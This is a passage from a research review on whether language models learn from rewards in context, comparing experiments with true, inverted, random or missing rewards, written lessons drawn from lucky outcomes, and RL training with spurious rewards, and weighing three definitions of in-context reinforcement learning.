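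False answers may do more harm when a program uses them to choose between prompts. In some runs, the program tested three rewritten prompts on 50 more questions and kept the best one if it beat the old prompt. Using wrong answers for both rewriting and selection lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic in the full version (p = 0.024). This is weak evidence because it was one of six exploratory tests with five runs per condition.

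Removing true scores also reduced performance in some searches. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that the model proposed worse instructions when the scores were hidden, even though the prompt still listed the earlier instructions from worst to best. The model may have needed the scores because the wording of an instruction reveals little about how well it works. With one model, "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy on school mathematics problems, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" gave 49.4%. In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024), models searched for the lowest point of a mathematical function using a list of earlier points and their values, and GPT-4 did worse without the values. These tests used only three and five runs per condition. They deleted the scores without falsifying them, so they suggest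 that true scores helped but don't show how the models would have responded to false ones.

### Lessons from bad luck

Some agents keep written lessons in their context instead of raw attempts, which can greatly reduce copying. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, replay fell from 30.5% to about 12% when reflections replaced the attempts. But the model that writes a lesson has to interpret an outcome that may have been due to luck.

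*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a chance success or error in one run affects the next decision. It used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method.

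A new session of the same model then had to choose a tool for the next run. It saw the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one note. The note was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact. The assigned outcomes resemble random rewards.

In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it remains much the better choice. The table shows how often the 11 models, on average, chose the worse tool:

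| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Models made many bad choices only when they read about the failure and the lesson together. They chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time when they read about the failure beside an irrelevant note, and 0.2% of the time when they read the lesson after a reported success.

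Models varied widely around the average. After a chance failure of the better tool, Qwen 3.8 Max followed the lesson to the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, though it also chose that tool in 4.3% of cases when given an irrelevant note. The rate was 27.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16.9% for Mistral Large 4, 12.5% for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and 10.5% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after such a failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so about 5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna about 3%. Nakayashiki counts neither model as carrying the chance failure forward, but the lesson probably had a small effect on both.

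Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because a recent failure could mean that the tool has just broken. In the example above, switching makes sense if the chance of a break is above about 28%, since (1 − 0.28) × the better tool's 84.2% is roughly the worse tool's 60.4%. Half of the records included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which rules out this reason for switching. The effect was about 4 percentage points with that statement and 18 without it, so most of the average comes from cases where some suspicion of a broken tool was reasonable.

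The lessons show how the error can arise. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other backup tool immediately if the first one failed. That is sensible advice within a single run, but the new session applied it to the start of the next run. By contrast, a lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described one failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool.

ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage the first kind of lesson. After a failure, the writer has to work out why it happened and how to prevent it, which assumes that the decision was flawed. Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for successes and failures, with the option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model,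 and Mistral Large 4's rate stayed between 15% and 19% throughout.

The instructions may also help explain why lucky successes had almost no effect. A success gives the writer no fault to correct, and the record still favors the better tool. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the scripted agent gave its reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one.

### Why a lesson might mislead more than a score

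One hypothesis is that a written lesson turns an outcome into an instruction, while a score leaves the model to work out what to do next. If a correct program is given a score of 0, the model can still judge the code for itself. But a lesson such as "switch tools after an error" gives the model a conclusion, often without showing how little evidence supports it.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Nakayashiki also tried a note that simply ordered the model to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, yet lessons misled both models. These models may follow an instruction only if it comes with a plausible reason, such as a recent failure it seems to address. Melcer's false answers also ended up as written instructions, without measurable harm. But those instructions were mostly general advice about how to answer, whereas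 Nakayashiki's lessons bore directly on the next choice.

Nakayashiki suggests a control in which a note in the same format records the failure as a plain fact and gives no advice. If models still switched tools, a second mention of the failure would be enough to explain the effect. If they no longer switched, the effect would come from the advice.

That would not compare lessons with scores, but a fixed-memory test on programming tasks could. All prompts would include the programs. Some would add true or flipped scores, and others would instead add a lesson that a model wrote after seeing the programs with those scores. If the hypothesis is right, flipping the scores should lower the pass rate more when the model reads the lesson than when it reads the scores. The experimenter would also need to read the lessons, in case the model that wrote them noticed that the scores were false and left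 them out.

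## Why do the studies disagree, and what would count as reinforcement learning?

The conflict is smaller than the studies' own summaries suggest. Monea and colleagues describe the gains under inverted verdicts as negligible, but their detailed results show otherwise for the Stochastic method, in which each prompt contains a random tenth of the stored episodes:

| Episodes stored | Verdicts shown | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
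|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of the run) | – | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Successes only | True | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All | True | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All | 10% inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All | None | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All | Inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Failures only | True | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Inverting every verdict weakened the learning but did not stop it. Accuracy still rose by 11 points on Banking77 and 20 on CLINC150. The model also averaged 30% and 41% correct over the 10,000 training questions, so the final test result was not a fluke. When all episodes stay in memory, replacing true verdicts with inverted ones removes 62% of the gain on Banking77 and 40% on CLINC150.

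The Naive method, which shows as many past episodes as fit in the context, did not improve when the verdicts were inverted. But it hardly learned from a mixture of successes and failures even when the verdicts were true (15.6% to 18.4% on Banking77), so inverting them could not have reduced its learning by much.

### The designs side by side

Even so, removing about half of a gain is very different from leaving it almost unchanged. The three studies differ in many ways that might matter:

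| | Monea and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in each episode | A new question | The same problem | The same problem |
| Can the model judge an attempt by reading it? | Partly with ordinary class names, not with meaningless ones | Largely, except for unseen abstracts | Probably, though nobody measured it |
| Form of the reward | A sentence | A number, sometimes for each step | A number for the whole attempt, with words in a side test |
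| Filtering by reward | Failures removed in the best methods, kept in the inverted test | None | None in the main runs |
| Attempts in the prompt | Up to about 1,000 (Stochastic) or 1,700 (Naive) on Banking77 | As many as fit | Up to 10 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and others | Mainly Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Main measure | Accuracy on 500 separate test questions | Score per attempt and best score so far | Score per attempt |
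| False or missing rewards | Inverted, 10% inverted, none | All zero, none | Flipped, random, none |

The choice of model can't explain the conflict by itself. The starting accuracies in Monea's inverted test match those of Llama 3.1 8B, and Kwon's team found no clear effect of false rewards when they repeated their ScienceWorld experiment with that model. Filtering can't explain the conflict either, because neither the inverted nor the flipped condition removed failures. Keeping only successes did raise Monea's accuracy with true verdicts by 20 points or more, which explains why the headline results are so high.

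Imprecise estimates may explain part of the disagreement. Monea's model lost 15 and 19 points when the verdicts were deleted, and losses that large would fall outside the intervals Kwon's team reported for their programming tasks. But the results might be compatible when losses are measured as shares of the gain. If the memory raised the MBPP+ pass rate by 0.15, Kwon's interval for the effect of deleting scores would include losses of up to 61% of that gain, and Monea's losses were 52% and 58%. Kwon's best estimate would be only 9%, so a real difference is still more likely than not.

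The wording of the reward could widen the gap. Monea's verdicts repeat the answer, as in "'declined transfer' is the correct answer! Good job!" When the experimenter inverts such a verdict, the prompt contains an explicit false label, which is much harder to overlook than a score of 0.2 in place of 0.8. In Kwon's side test in ScienceWorld, which partly isolates the effect of wording, flipped words hurt performance but flipped numbers did not. However, the four phrases used in that test rated whole attempts and never stated a correct answer.

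Memory size could also matter, since the effect of false labels in ordinary in-context learning grew with the number of examples. Monea's team tried shorter contexts, with room for 34 or 74 Banking77 episodes, and found that longer ones generally worked better. But they varied context length only with true rewards, so the result doesn't show whether a longer memory makes false rewards more harmful.

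Song's experiments are much closer to Kwon's, and both teams use ScienceWorld. Song's prompts show the reward for each step, which can show which action made progress, while Kwon's give only the total. Song's team also used different models and instructions, and plotted the best score so far in their main comparison of altered prompts. No result separates the effects of these differences. The most direct way to find out whether the two studies disagree would be to run Song's version of ScienceWorld with flipped and random rewards and report the score of each attempt.

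Repeating the task lets the model use its old attempts as drafts, so Kwon's attempts could produce a large gain without any help from the scores. In Monea's Banking77 runs, by contrast, copying a random class from memory is right only about once in 77 tries if the classes are equally common. Nobody has isolated the effect of repeating the task, for example by asking Monea's model the same question repeatedly with true and inverted verdicts.

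### What the reward adds to the attempt

The most promising explanation is that Monea's model got much more information from the reward than it could have worked out from its attempts, while Kwon's model could judge its own programs to some extent. A small extension of the earlier calculation shows that this difference could produce both results even if the two models trusted rewards equally.

Suppose the model's own estimate of an attempt with true reward r is

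v = ½ + k(r − ½)

where k is 1 if it reads quality perfectly and 0 if it can't tell good attempts from bad ones. It gives the displayed score a weight w and its own estimate a weight 1 − w. With a flipped score of 1 − r, its judgement becomes

½ + [(1 − w)k − w] · (r − ½)

The model ranks the attempts correctly while the bracket is positive, that is, while w is below k/(1 + k). This limit is 0.5 for a model that reads quality perfectly (k = 1) and about 0.17 at k = 0.2. A model that always gives scores a weight of 0.3 would therefore favor its best attempt when k = 1 and its worst when k = 0.2.

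The best evidence for this explanation is Monea's comparison of ordinary and meaningless class names. Without verdicts, accuracy rose by about 14 points on both datasets when the names were ordinary but did not rise when they were meaningless. This shows that attempts help less when the model can't interpret them, but not that false rewards then do more harm. The bandit results also fit this explanation, since larger models followed rewards when the options themselves gave no information.

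The Game of 24 results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4.1 grades its own attempts there, yet performance dropped when Song's team removed the rewards or set them to zero. This is weak counterevidence, since both changes did more than take away information. A model may also be able to judge its attempts but not do so unless asked, in which case a reward helps by reminding it.

None of the three studies measured k. Kwon's team could have asked Qwen-3.5-9B to rank ten of its programs without scores, then compared its ranking with the test results. Its attempts passed only about a quarter of the MBPP+ tests on average, so we can't assume it can recognize a good program. A stronger test would keep the programs and change what the reward measures. In one version the score would be the pass rate, and in the other it would depend on a hidden preference among equally valid programs. If this explanation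 is right, flipping the scores should hurt performance much more in the second version.

### Random rewards when the weights do change

Kwon's team concludes that direct ICRL is better understood as in-context learning than as RL. One argument for this is that the model improves as much with random rewards as with true ones. But ordinary RL, which changes a model's weights, can also improve the model when the rewards are random.

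Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with an RL method called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each problem, compares each answer's reward with the others in the group, and adjusts the weights to favor the better-rewarded ones. The team then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
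|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced 74% of the gain from training with true rewards. Training with random rewards would not count as reinforcement learning by the argument above, even though it used a standard RL algorithm.

The result is puzzling because random rewards give the basic policy gradient no direction on average. If the reward R is independent of the attempt τ, and so is the baseline b, then

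E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(τ; θ)] = E[R − b] · E[∇ log π(τ; θ)] = 0

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, so the model can't make every attempt more likely. Any consistent improvement has to come from something the equation leaves out.

*Spurious Rewards* suggests that random rewards can help because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, an update stops raising the probability of a word that starts at 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. A word at 0.90 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. This model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, and answers with such code tend to be correct more often. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards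 actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any word for word. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers.

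Part of the gain on MATH-500 may also have come from formatting. Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, which they had not seen in training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without that format. This resembles the domain effect in context.

A third explanation is that the model is already strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. It notes that Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

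*Probe with Participation Trophies* shows why neither memorized answers nor the quality of the attempts is likely to be the whole explanation. Its problems were synthetic, and it trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. The early version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had seen 5 billion more tokens from a more specialized mixture. Each combination had 16 runs:

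| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Early | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Early version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Early | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, so the contrast with the first row depends on a single run. The evidence in the last two rows is much firmer, because their averages would still be about 2 and 12 points without their best runs.

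Random rewards were also unreliable across the later stage of OLMo-2's training. Average gains at 12 checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. This fits the instability that Wu's team saw. A few successful runs can therefore misrepresent the usual effect of random rewards.

### What carries over to learning in context

Improvement under random rewards doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. Strictly, neither does improvement under rewards that favor wrong answers, since training on incorrect labels added 24.1 points. Testing whether a model learns from reward requires checking how the reward affects particular attempts, as well as whether the average score rises.

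Results with false rewards may also depend heavily on the model and the benchmark. The original HumanEval and MBPP problems date from 2021, long before Qwen-3.5-9B. If the model's training data included their solutions, a past attempt could help it recall a solution, whatever score the attempt received. Kwon and colleagues do not report a test for this, but they could use Wu's method of cutting problems short or, better still, use newly written problems.

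Clues about the task can help in both settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* replaced the questions with random tokens during training. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random rewards gave no information about which answers were correct, so the instruction must have helped bring out an ability the model already had.

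The mechanisms proposed for weight training mostly don't apply to a model with fixed weights. Clipping acts on weight updates, and such a model has none. Chance updates can't accumulate in its weights either, although chance attempts can accumulate in its memory. The large, erratic gains in weight training therefore do little to explain why Kwon's model improved so consistently.

Weight training also differs from learning in context because researchers chose the update rule, so they know beforehand that it makes rewarded answers more likely, even when a coin toss decides the reward. Nobody wrote such a rule for a language model reading its context, so researchers have to infer from its behavior whether one exists. A gain that is the same without rewards is no evidence of one. Kwon's result therefore removes a reason to believe that models do reinforcement learning in context, but it doesn't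 prove that they don't.

### Three definitions

The evidence needed to prove that a model does reinforcement learning in context depends on the definition. Moeini and colleagues give the broadest one. They define reinforcement learning algorithms as learning algorithms for sequential decision-making problems, and they explicitly include imitation learning. Under this definition, a model that improves by imitating its past attempts could be doing reinforcement learning in context, even without a reward.

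But plain copying would not produce that improvement. If a model reproduced one of its ten past attempts at random, its expected score would be the average of those ten. Kwon's model must have repaired its drafts, chosen the better ones or understood the task more clearly. "Imitation" is a loose name for this, and the broad definition doesn't specify which of these processes should count.

Song and colleagues look for several signs of RL in their "duck test". The model should obtain higher rewards, balance exploration with exploitation, improve as its context grows, and do worse when the context is short or the reward is missing. They also expect RL to learn from failure. They describe prompt optimization that keeps only the best attempts as closer to supervised learning, a description that also seems to fit Monea's filtered methods. Monea's team disagrees, because their model has to find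 successes by exploring rather than getting them from an expert.

The narrowest definition is the one Kwon and colleagues use. Reward must make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The table compares the main findings with all three definitions:

| Finding | Broad definition | Duck test | Reward raises good attempts and lowers bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monea: large gains from successes alone | Met | Partly met, with no learning from failure | Not tested, since every verdict in the prompt is "correct" |
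| Monea: true verdicts beat inverted ones | Met | Partly met, since correct feedback matters | Likely, but without a count of repeated answers |
| Song: performance drops with zero or missing rewards | Met | Met | Not tested |
| Kwon: similar gains with true, false and missing scores | Met | Not met, since missing scores cause no clear drop | No support |
| Kwon: scores slightly change which attempts the model repeats | Met | Partly met, since the shift favors higher scores | Met or not, depending on the baseline |

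The real dispute is over the last row. The scores meet Kwon's requirement when the baseline is the same attempts without scores, but not when it is no memory, because the model still repeated its worst program more often than it would have without seeing it. Kwon's team cites the small shifts as a reason to call the process in-context learning, but doesn't say how large they would have to be to count as reinforcement learning.

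In-context learning and reinforcement learning can also occur together, because "in context" describes where the information comes from and "reinforcement" describes how the learner uses rewards. Laskin's transformer, which kept improving in new tasks with fixed weights, did both. For an ordinary language model, the size of the difference in performance between true and flipped rewards is more informative than either name, provided the experimenter also reports how well the model can judge its attempts without rewards.
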